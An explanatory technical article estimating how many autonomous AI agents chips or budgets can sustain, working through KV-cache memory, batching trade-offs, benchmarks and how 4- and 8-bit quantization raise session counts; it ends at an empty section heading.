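# How quantization and distillation lower the cost of AI, and how many autonomous agents an actor can then run

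## What is being counted, and the two ways to count it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a file editor, reads the result and carries on, without a person prompting each step. Every running agent uses chip memory, computation and money, which limits how many an actor can run at once. Making the model cheaper to run raises that limit. Much of the saving comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

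The ceiling on how many agents can run matters to economists because it limits how much labour AI could supply, and to people who work on security because it limits what a laboratory or a single person could do with agents. Published estimates vary enormously. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Such estimates depend on what a running model needs and what an agent does all day.

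### What a running model needs

Running a trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, must stay in memory while it runs. The chips that serve large models hold them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and in short supply. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves computation, but all the weights must still be in memory.

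A server can run more than one agent because many sessions can share one copy of the weights. Each session has its own context, which is the text the model uses to produce the next token, including its instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far. The model computes intermediate results for every token of context and reuses them for every later token, so the server stores them in a KV cache, which grows with the context. The memory left for these caches after the weights are loaded limits how many sessions fit.

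Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the input, many tokens in parallel. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch weights and cached results from memory. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports speeds for both phases on an AMD MI300X chip running Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Prefill from scratch ran at 10,000 to 13,000 tokens a second, and decode ran at 20 to 190 tokens a second per session. The server decodes for many sessions at once, so its total decode speed is closer to its prefill speed than the per-session figure is.

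### An hour of an agent's work

The best public record of what agents do comes from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, who collected logs from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and about 357,000 model calls. The agents spent 2,783 hours actually working on requests, and dividing the totals by those hours gives an average agent-hour, meaning one session running for one hour:

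| In one hour of work | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Model calls | 128 |
| Tool calls | 155 |
| Tokens reread from the cache | 18.9 million |
| Fresh input tokens | 840,000 |
| Output tokens | 67,000 |

Each model call sends the whole conversation again, so a median call in these logs took in about 119,000 tokens of old context and 875 new ones, and produced 214. With a cache, the server processes little more than the new tokens at each call instead of the whole history. In the 216 recorded terminal tasks that *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) replayed, 98.2% of prompt tokens repeated the preceding call.

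Providers bill cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the price of fresh input, but the *TraceLab* data contained so many that they made up 59.5% of the cost. Output made up 11.2%. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) found that with good caching, decode (the generation of output) dominates execution. The two results are compatible because the *TraceLab* percentages are shares of cost in dollars, while Yuan and colleagues looked at how the work executes.

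Tools took up about 60% of the working time and the model's generation about 41% (the two overlap slightly). It is uncertain how far these shares apply to other work, because the developers were logging their own research and all of it was coding. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten kinds of agent application. In five of them, tools and environments accounted for most of the delay, or for about as much of it as the model did.

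The agents also waited for a person during 92.3% of the time that the developers' sessions were open. Counting every open session as a running agent would therefore give a number more than ten times too high. The sensible convention is to count a session as running only while the model is generating or a tool is working, even though an idle session may still hold memory.

### The two formulas

For an actor with known hardware, the estimate is a product:

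*number of agents = chips × share of chips used for inference × agents per chip*

The share matters because laboratories also need chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put it at around 44% for OpenAI in 2025. The number of agents per chip is hard to estimate because it depends on the model, the length of the context and the speed required for each agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own results of 57.5 concurrent agents on a GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200. With 10,000 chips and a 44% share, the formula gives 253,000 agents on the GB300 and about 6,200 on the H200.

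That 41-fold gap deserves some suspicion because it comes from the vendor and holds for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at a required response speed that an older chip may barely be able to meet. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index of inference performance gives a factor of eight for the same step. It adds that the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput in a check on another large model, Kimi K3.

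Independent measurement helps, but it also depends on the tester's choices. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a method that keeps simulated coding agents busy on a system and records how total throughput trades off against each agent's speed. It imitates tool calls with pauses of up to five seconds, but in the developers' logs, tool calls of over a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Real agents may therefore leave a chip free for longer than the simulated ones do, and the chip could serve more of them if it had enough memory to hold their caches while their tools run.

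Counting computing power alone is not enough either. The usual unit, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform on paper. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that this measure grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. An estimate that assumed a fixed number of agents per H100-equivalent would therefore have missed more than 40% of the capacity at the end of that year.

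An actor who buys access needs a different calculation:

*number of agents = money per hour ÷ cost of an agent-hour*

The cost of an agent-hour is the number of tokens of each type in the table above, multiplied by the price of that type and added together. At the list prices Zhu and colleagues used, their data give about $14.50. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cache reads at $0.20 per million. At these prices, the same hour costs $3.80 for cache reads, $6.70 for fresh input and $2.70 for output, or roughly $13 before any surcharge for writing to the cache. A budget of $1,000 an hour would run about 76 such agents at once, assuming that Fable would use as many tokens as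 the models in the logs, which it might not.

Small changes in listed prices can change the result considerably. Fable 5, an earlier version, cost $1 per million cached tokens, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1*. At that price, rereading alone would cost $18.90 an hour.

The formulas give the same count when an actor rents chips by the hour, because the cost of an agent-hour is then the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of agents it runs. A chip that rents for $4 an hour and runs 20 agents costs 20 cents per agent-hour. A price per token also has to cover the seller's other costs and profit, so someone who buys tokens may get fewer agents for the same money than someone who rents chips and keeps them fully used. The budget formula fails for very large buyers because it assumes that more chips are for sale at the going price. Li and Bye start from projected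 HBM shipments because the supply of that memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.

### What quantization, distillation and training change

Quantization raises the number of agents each chip can run, without changing the number of chips. Using fewer bits per number shrinks the weights, and the KV caches if the operator quantizes those too, so more sessions fit into the same memory. The chip also fetches less data for each token, and many chips perform low-precision operations faster. In the budget formula, the same gain appears as a lower price per agent-hour, provided that whoever runs the model passes the saving on. Sometimes quantization lets a model fit on a machine that could not hold it before, which raises that machine's agent count from zero. Quantization may also reduce accuracy, which neither formula includes.

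Distillation replaces the original model, the teacher, with a different one, the student. The student usually has fewer weights and needs less memory and computation per token, so distillation too raises the number of agents per chip and lowers the cost of an agent-hour. For the same supply of chips, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives figures of 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of model can therefore change the number of agents by a factor of 30 or more, but these two models were built separately, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of distillation. A student may also fail at tasks its teacher can do, in which case the larger fleet could get less done.

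Neither formula includes the cost of training, which an actor pays once and which determines who has a model to run. The number of copies depends on the cost of inference, which recurs with every copy. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls a cutting-edge model a multi-billion-dollar undertaking and counts only five companies that have been able to spend on that scale. An actor with the chips to train a model can also use them for inference afterwards. In a 2022 essay, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Counting AGIs*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without paying to train it.

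### One fleet, four numbers

If a fleet of 100 agents runs day and night for a week, it has 100 *concurrent agents*. Both formulas give only the number of concurrent agents.

The *working hours supplied* are 100 × 168, or 16,800 a week. At 40 hours a week each, that equals 420 full-time employees. Li and Bye make the same conversion, which is why their count of workers is more than four times their count of agents. The conversion compares only time, and an agent may do far more in an hour than a person does, or may spend the hour on a mistake.

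Converting hours to *tasks completed* requires the length of a task and the success rate. Suppose an attempt takes two agent-hours and 60% of attempts succeed. The fleet then makes 8,400 attempts and finishes 5,040 tasks. Both assumptions are invented here, and good values are hard to find. Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers had GPT-5 using between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Quality is also a problem. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* list reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the organisation's standard for an employee when tried on real tasks from its own work.

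The last number is how many *agents can work unsupervised*. If the owner would leave the agents alone only with routine jobs, and these make up a fifth of the work, that number is 20 out of 100. The other 80 can still run, but people have to check on them, and the owner may run out of people to do this before running out of chips.

The number of agents one person runs at once varies widely. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from the analytics vendor Jellyfish Research, reports that 84% of Claude Code users ran at most two agents at a time. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a prototype operating system for one engineer. If 1,000 of them ran throughout, they used about 192,000 agent-hours on one finished task.

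### Who runs the agents

The hardware formula applies most naturally to a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models, even if it doesn't own the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, which was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

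A company or state that buys access pays by the token, so the budget formula applies. The buyer can use the strongest models on sale without training anything, but only on the seller's terms, and the seller can cut off access.

A group that runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, does not answer to such a seller. It needs enough chips, owned or rented, to hold the model. Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion weights that the French company Mistral released in December 2025, requires at least four H100s, according to *AI Roundup 148*.

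Mistral released a related model with 24 billion weights alongside it for local use. At 4 bits per weight, the weights take up about 12 gigabytes, which a good consumer graphics card can hold with some room left for the KV cache. For one person with such a card, the hardware formula reduces to its last term, because the person has one chip and can use all of it for inference.

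## How many agents fit on one server

The number of agents per chip is the only term in the hardware formula that an owner can't find on an invoice. It depends on how much memory is left after the weights are loaded, how fast the chip can fetch data from that memory (the memory's bandwidth), and how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Whichever runs out first sets the limit. For agents, that is often memory, because their contexts are long.

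### Fitting the sessions into memory

A hypothetical server has eight chips, each with 288 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes (TB) a second, about what Nvidia's B300 offers. Together the chips have 2,304 GB of memory and 64 TB a second of bandwidth. The server runs a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. The weights take up 2,000 GB, which leaves 304 GB for the KV caches.

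The number of sessions that fit in 304 GB depends on the model's design. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of the same size, needs 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens if each stored value takes 8 bits. That is 35 KB per token, or 70 KB at 16 bits. At 16 bits, a session with 100,000 tokens of context needs 7 GB, so 43 such sessions fit.

The context makes an enormous difference to the result. On the same server, with the same 70 KB per token:

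| Context per session | Cache per session | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.7 GB | 434 |
| 27,000 tokens | 1.9 GB | 160 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7 GB | 43 |
| 262,000 tokens | 18 GB | 16 |
| 1 million tokens | 70 GB | 4 |

Even 70 KB per token is small for a model this large. Kimi uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary of each token instead of the full intermediate results. Attention is the operation that relates each new token to the earlier ones. The compression leaves the chip with far less data to store and fetch, but according to Epoch AI, it roughly quadruples the arithmetic attention requires during decode.

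### How fast they can run

One decoding step can produce a token for every session, but the server must read every session's cache as well as the weights. When memory is full, reading all of it takes at least 2,304 ÷ 64,000 seconds, or 36 milliseconds. Each session therefore gets at most about 28 tokens a second, and the server produces at most about 1,200 in total. The agents in the developers' logs wrote faster, at roughly 45 tokens a second while the model was generating.

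Running fewer sessions would hardly speed up a model that used every weight for every token. Reading the weights alone takes 31 ms, so even a single session could not exceed 32 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model can speed up more because it divides most of its weights into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If 40 billion weights are active per token, a single session needs 80 GB of weights at each step, which the server can read in little more than 1 ms.

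As more sessions join, their tokens use different experts, so the server has to read more of the model at each step. If each token uses 8 of 384 experts in every layer, chosen at random, 43 sessions would use about 60% of the experts, and the step would take roughly 24 ms. The 36 ms in the example is the time for a step that uses all of the experts, which is a cautious assumption for a batch this small.

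The arithmetic in such a step takes little time by comparison. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so with 40 billion active weights, 43 tokens need about 3.4 trillion operations. If each chip can perform 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, the eight chips together can finish in less than 0.2 ms. Attention adds more operations, and its share grows with the length of the context, but a chip that is decoding still spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

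Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic, because the server reads the weights once and applies them to thousands of input tokens in parallel. On the hypothetical server, a fresh prompt of 100,000 tokens needs at least 0.4 seconds of all eight chips' time, not counting attention.

### Batching, and its price in speed

Handling many sessions in one pass is called batching. It works because the cost of fetching a weight is the same whether one session uses it or a hundred do. Epoch AI worked through the gain for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights, where every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For *B* simultaneous users, the time to complete the whole batch is approximately

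*time in ms = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B*

The first expression is the time spent on arithmetic, which grows with every user. In the second, 869 ms is the time spent reading the weights over 1,000 steps, a fixed amount shared by all users, and the rest is the time spent reading each user's cache. Up to about 870 users, adding users mostly spreads the 869 ms over more of them, so total output rises steeply. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and doubling the batch to 1,740 would halve each user's speed without increasing total output.

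With 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point comes at only 130 users, because the computation for attention grows faster than the amount of data to fetch. Attention can therefore become the limit well before bandwidth does. However, the formula assumes that each request processes its entire input, and an agent whose earlier context is still cached avoids most of that work.

Two other techniques use the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. With chunked prefill, the server processes pieces of new input while it waits for memory during decode. With speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI puts the gain from speculative decoding at a factor of three for decode and 1.6 to 2 overall. Speculative decoding stops helping once arithmetic is the limit, because no capacity is idle.

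Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so that a long new prompt doesn't delay sessions already generating text. Whether this works better than sharing chips depends on the response times required. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that TaiChi, a research system that tries to combine the benefits of both arrangements, served up to 40% more requests within its time limits than the best conventional setups.

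Whatever the arrangement, each session runs more slowly when a server handles more of them. The same article reports results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November 2026. With five requests at a time, each received 160.9 tokens a second, and the first token arrived within about 0.2 seconds in 90% of cases. With 1,536 requests, each received 31.9 tokens a second and that wait grew to more than nine seconds, but total output was 61 times higher. An owner could accurately give the system's capacity as either 5 or 1,536 sessions, depending on how fast each session needs to be.

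The trade-off is milder in the middle of the range. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured 1,074 tokens a second per H200 on Kimi K2 family models when each user got 23 tokens a second, and 974 when each got 30. Throughput fell by only 9%, but the H200 served about 30% fewer users because each took a larger share.

Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every response-time target. As the load rises, goodput peaks and then falls, even while throughput is still climbing, because the server admits more requests than it can finish on time. Counting sessions at the setting with the highest throughput is therefore a mistake. A nine-second wait may be tolerable for an agent working overnight, but the average agent in the logs made 128 calls an hour, and nine seconds before each of them adds up to 19 minutes.

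### Keeping the caches, and moving them

Prefix caching reuses the cache from one call to the next. Without it, a server would have had to process 137 times as many tokens for the median call in the developers' logs.

If 43 agents each made 128 calls an hour and the hypothetical server processed 100,000 tokens from scratch every time, prefill would occupy it for at least 2,200 seconds of every hour, not counting attention. With the cache, the 875 new tokens of a median call take a few milliseconds. The saving depends on the earlier text staying exactly the same, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If an agent's software edits something near the beginning of the context, the server has to recompute everything after the edit.

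Caching can remove more of the work for some groups of users than for others. In the developers' logs, cached reads made up about 95% of tokens. Peter Walker, head of data at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, published figures in August 2026 that put the share for agents at roughly 70%. OpenRouter's traffic covers many kinds of agent and provider, some of which may cache poorly or not at all. The lower share leaves 30% of tokens to process or generate instead of 5%, which is six times as much work for the same total number of tokens.

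A session's cache takes up memory even when the session is idle. While an agent waits for a tool, the server can move the agent's cache out of HBM and into DRAM, the server's ordinary memory, or onto flash drives. Fetching a 7 GB cache back over a 50 GB/s link takes 0.14 seconds and almost no arithmetic, while recomputing the cache would occupy all eight chips for much longer.

The agents in the logs were generating for only about 41% of their working time, so the hypothetical server's 43 places could serve about 105 running agents if the server moved every waiting session out of HBM. If it moved only sessions whose tool calls lasted more than a minute, it could serve about 86. These figures are optimistic, because agents on a slow server spend a larger part of their time generating.

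DRAM adds less cache capacity than its size suggests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) explains that serving software typically also copies everything in the HBM cache to DRAM, so the DRAM only helps much if it is 1.5 to 3 times as big as the HBM cache. With 3 TB of DRAM, the hypothetical server could hold the caches of about 385 more sessions after reserving space for the copies.

The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested what happens when caches don't fit in HBM. According to Nexithon Technologies, they ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300 chips with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for eight hours per configuration. With HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work was recomputing context the server had already seen, and only 44% of successful requests produced a first token within five seconds. Adding flash storage raised that share to 97% and multiplied output by 3.7. WEKA sells such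 storage and had a strong incentive to choose a load at which HBM runs out, but servers do have to recompute context when their caches don't fit.

A server sometimes can't use a cache it already holds. In one setup that Quilici and colleagues tested with another model, MiniMax M3, each of four groups of chips kept its own private part of the cache. When a 300,000-token session resumed on a group that didn't hold its cache, the server recomputed the whole session. Only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have.

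### What the simple sum leaves out

The figure of 43 sessions assumes that eight chips share a single pool of memory, which holds only weights and caches. A real server also needs working memory for its calculations and software. The estimate also assumes that every session has the same amount of context, but real sessions vary widely. In the *AgentX* runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. A session with 675,000 tokens would take 47 GB on the hypothetical server, nearly seven times as much as an average session.

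Speed drops more than capacity because chips in a server exchange intermediate results over a network at every step and rarely reach their rated bandwidth. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5. The model fit best with 65% of the rated arithmetic speed, 30% of the rated bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The 30% includes time lost to communication between chips.

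With these corrections, the 36 ms step becomes about 125 ms, and each of the 43 sessions gets 8 tokens a second. Speculative decoding might raise that to about 24. The uncorrected figure of 28 tokens a second is therefore close to what a well-tuned server could deliver, but only because the optimisations and losses it leaves out roughly cancel each other.

### Agents per chip in tests

Tests avoid many of these assumptions but require others. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports tests in which simulated agents replayed recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns. The testers doubled the number of agents until the system missed a speed or response-time target, then narrowed the range to find the largest number it could sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, they set speed targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. At each level, three quarters of requests had to reach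 the target speed, and 95% had to produce a first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively.

The tests allowed techniques that commercial providers use, such as cache reuse and speculative decoding, and included accuracy checks so that nobody could gain capacity by degrading the output. But Nvidia tuned the configurations for its newest chips, while Artificial Analysis itself built those for the H200 and AMD's MI355X, and cautions that these two may have more room for improvement. Some of the 41-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 may therefore come from tuning.

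Artificial Analysis also counted agents per megawatt, which is useful for operators who can't get enough electricity. Wccftech gives 61,400 for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. The GB300 thus runs 24 times as many agents per megawatt, compared with 41 times as many per chip. The difference is smaller per megawatt because the GB300 uses more power. The figures imply about 940 watts per chip, against 540 for the H200. The measurement covers only the processor and its HBM, so a data center with one megawatt for everything, including cooling, would run considerably fewer agents.

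Artificial Analysis has since made total throughput, which includes cached input tokens, its main result. Converting that total into a number of agents requires care because most of the tokens may be input. In the developers' logs, only about one token in 300 was output, so a server that handled 100,000 tokens a second with the same mix would generate about 340 output tokens a second.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* lists 8,047 tokens a second per GB300 at 50 tokens a second per user. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 161 agents per chip, which is probably far too many because the first figure appears to include input tokens.

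For *AgentX*, Quilici and colleagues replayed 393 of their own firm's Claude Code sessions, keeping the original timing of the requests. The contexts were much longer than those in AA-AgentPerf, where the average input was about 27,000 tokens. Eight B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro could hold about 43 million tokens of cache in HBM. With 384 sessions running, or 48 per chip, 91% of the input came from that cache. Eight B200 chips could hold only 22 million tokens, and with 196 sessions running, 73% of the input came from HBM and nearly 20% from DRAM.

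The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but almost twice as much room for session caches. The weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the additional memory goes to sessions. For the same reason, a chip with somewhat less memory may have no room for sessions at all. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, doesn't fit on a single B200 server.

The testers chose the load of 384 sessions, which did not have to meet a fixed speed target, unlike those in AA-AgentPerf. Still, the result is consistent with the test by WEKA and Nebius, which used the same model and type of server. At 384 sessions, the contexts slightly exceeded HBM capacity, and at 512 the server was recomputing most of its work. HBM alone can probably support about 400 coding sessions on such a server.

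That is nine times the 43 in the worked example, on chips with the same memory. Part of the reason is that the example uses 16 bits per weight, while the testers must have used fewer. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, which at 16 bits would need 3,200 GB, more than the server can hold. Its cache also takes less space per token. Session length explains less of the difference, since 43 million tokens divided by 384 sessions is about 112,000 each, close to the 100,000 in the example.

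### Why peak arithmetic is a poor guide

H100-equivalents compare chips by peak arithmetic speed alone. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens.

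By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations, according to Nexithon Technologies. Estimating how many agents an H100 can run by scaling down a GB300's number in proportion to arithmetic speed would therefore give a figure ten times too high. The index also rates a GB300 at 8 times an H200, which implies that an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100. The H200 and H100 have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory.

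In the index, each chip in a GB300 rack has 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in an eight-chip B300 server, because the rack closely connects 72 chips instead of eight. The larger group can spread one copy of the weights over more chips, which leaves each chip more memory for caches. It can also batch enough sessions to keep all the experts in use.

The world's stock of chips shows the same effect. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on this index (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, B300 and GB300, made up half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents.

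The index is calculated from hardware specifications and ignores how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. This may be why a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput on Kimi K3. The 262,000-token context used in the index also favours chips with a lot of memory. The differences between chip generations would probably be smaller with short contexts, where arithmetic speed matters more.

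The growth rate may not last either. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total stock. Epoch AI expects each chip in the next generation, Vera Rubin, to have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, a much smaller gain than from the H200 to the GB300.

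## Quantization: the same model in fewer bits

An owner who can't get newer chips can still run more agents on the old ones by storing the model in fewer bits. In the worked example, 1 trillion weights at 16 bits each took up 2,000 of the server's 2,304 GB. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so quantizing to 4 bits means replacing each weight with the nearest of 16 values. Different parts of the model can each use their own set of 16, since a single set would be far too coarse for the whole model.

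### Rounding to a shared scale

The simplest method gives a group of numbers one scale, *s*, and stores each number *x* as a small integer *q*:

*q = clip(round(x ÷ s))*

*restored value = s × q*

Clipping replaces an out-of-range integer with the nearest allowed one. Many 4-bit methods use the integers from −7 to 7. If *s* is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7, no integer needs clipping.

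For example, a group of five weights whose largest value is 0.70 has a scale *s* of 0.1. The second and third columns of the table show the result. No weight is off by more than 0.05, which is half the scale.

| Original weight | Integer, s = 0.1 | Restored | Integer, s = 1 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
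| 0.48 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a sixth weight of 7.0 forces the scale up to 1, which gives the last two columns. The outlier is stored exactly, but four of the five ordinary weights become zero and the other is off by 0.3. Keeping the scale at 0.1 would keep the rounding errors in those five small but clip the outlier to 0.7, a tenth of its true value. Much of the research on quantization is about avoiding this tradeoff.

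*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a common variant of the formula, which spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and largest values in the group. The step for *b* bits is then (max − min) ÷ (2^*b* − 1). This variant uses the levels better when the values are mostly positive or mostly negative, but an outlier still widens the step.

### Small blocks with their own scales

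If each small block of numbers has its own scale, an outlier reduces the precision of only the other numbers in its block, but the extra scales take up memory. *FP4 All the Way* (2025) describes two 4-bit formats of this kind, MXFP4 and NVFP4, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support. Both use floating-point numbers instead of evenly spaced integers, with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. They are closest together near zero, where most weights lie.

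In MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each takes (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits. NVFP4 also has a scale for each whole table of weights, but that adds almost nothing per weight.

MXFP4 scales must also be powers of two, while NVFP4 scales can take values in between. An MXFP4 block whose ideal scale is 1.1 therefore has to use 1 and clip its largest values, or use 2 and leave nearly half of its range unused. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that both formats lose accuracy when developers apply them to a finished model, with MXFP4 losing a relative 10% or so. A better rounding method brought MXFP4's accuracy to within 1–2% of NVFP4's. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) added NVFP4's extra scale to MXFP4 and found that average accuracy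 generally fell.

*Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026) tested image-recognition models whose intermediate values were in 4-bit floating point. Accuracy collapsed for most of them when the values had no block scales. Retraining helped, but a retrained MobileNetV4 still scored 46.8 percentage points lower without the scales than with NVFP4.

A "4-bit model" also has parts stored in more than 4 bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that store their experts, over 90% of all weights, in MXFP4. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (65 GB), an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The smaller one averages 5.3 bits because its unquantized parts are a larger share of the total. For any open model, the average is the file size in bits divided by the number of weights.

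### Weights, activations and caches

An operator can quantize the weights alone. The chip then fetches 4-bit weights from memory and converts them back to 16 bits before it multiplies. This saves memory and bandwidth, the main limits on decode, but the arithmetic takes as long as before, so prefill gains little.

Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but to get this speedup the operator has to quantize the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for each token) as well as the weights. Activations are harder to quantize because they tend to have larger outliers and change with every input, so the operator can't calculate the ideal scales in advance.

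Quantizing the KV cache is a separate decision, and it makes each additional session cheaper.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines several of these options in one model. The experts have 4-bit weights, but the chips multiply in 8 bits, because current hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit by 8-bit ones. DeepSeek-AI calculates that future hardware could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. In the cache, the values that record each token's position keep 16 bits and the others have 8, which nearly halves the cache.

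### The server at 8 and 4 bits

On the hypothetical server, with 100,000 tokens of context per session, quantization changes the count as follows:

| Bits per weight | Bits per cached value | Memory for weights | Memory for caches | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 2,000 GB | 304 GB | 43 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 GB | 1,304 GB | 186 |
| 4 | 16 | 500 GB | 1,804 GB | 257 |
| 4 | 8 | 500 GB | 1,804 GB | 515 |

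The last figure is twelve times the first, and the first step alone raises the count more than fourfold. At 16 bits, the weights fill 87% of the memory and the sessions share the rest. Halving the size of the weights frees 1,000 GB, enough for 143 more sessions. Halving it again frees only 500 GB, which raises the count by 38% from 186.

The gain from the first step, from 16 to 8 bits, depends on how tightly the model fits in memory. On a server with twice as much memory, that step would also raise the count by only 38%. Any multiplier quoted for quantization therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular machine.

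Quantizing the cache from 16 to 8 bits doubles the count wherever it starts, because each session then needs 3.5 GB instead of 7.

The block scales slightly reduce this gain. At 4.25 bits per weight, the weights need 531 GB and the number of sessions in the last row falls to 506. At 4.5 bits, it falls to 497. ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* lists a 4-bit file for a model with about a trillion weights at 543.6 GiB, or 584 GB, which would leave room for a similar number of sessions, 491.

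Quantization doesn't make a full server faster for each agent, because the server still reads 2,304 GB at every decoding step. Each session still gets about 28 tokens a second, while total output grows with the number of sessions, from about 1,200 tokens a second to 14,300. If the owner keeps the number of sessions at 43 instead, a step with 4-bit weights and 8-bit caches reads at most 650 GB, and each session could get nearly 100 tokens a second.

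With 515 sessions, though, processing time matters as well as memory. Agents in the developers' logs each took in about 840,000 tokens of fresh input an hour. At full 16-bit speed, the server needs 3.4 seconds of every hour to process that input for one agent, about two and a half minutes for 43 agents, and about 29 minutes for 515. During that time, it has less capacity for decode. Attention adds to the processing time. Multiplying in 8 bits could cut the 29 minutes roughly in half, which is a good reason to quantize activations once memory is less of a constraint.

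### Rounding a finished model

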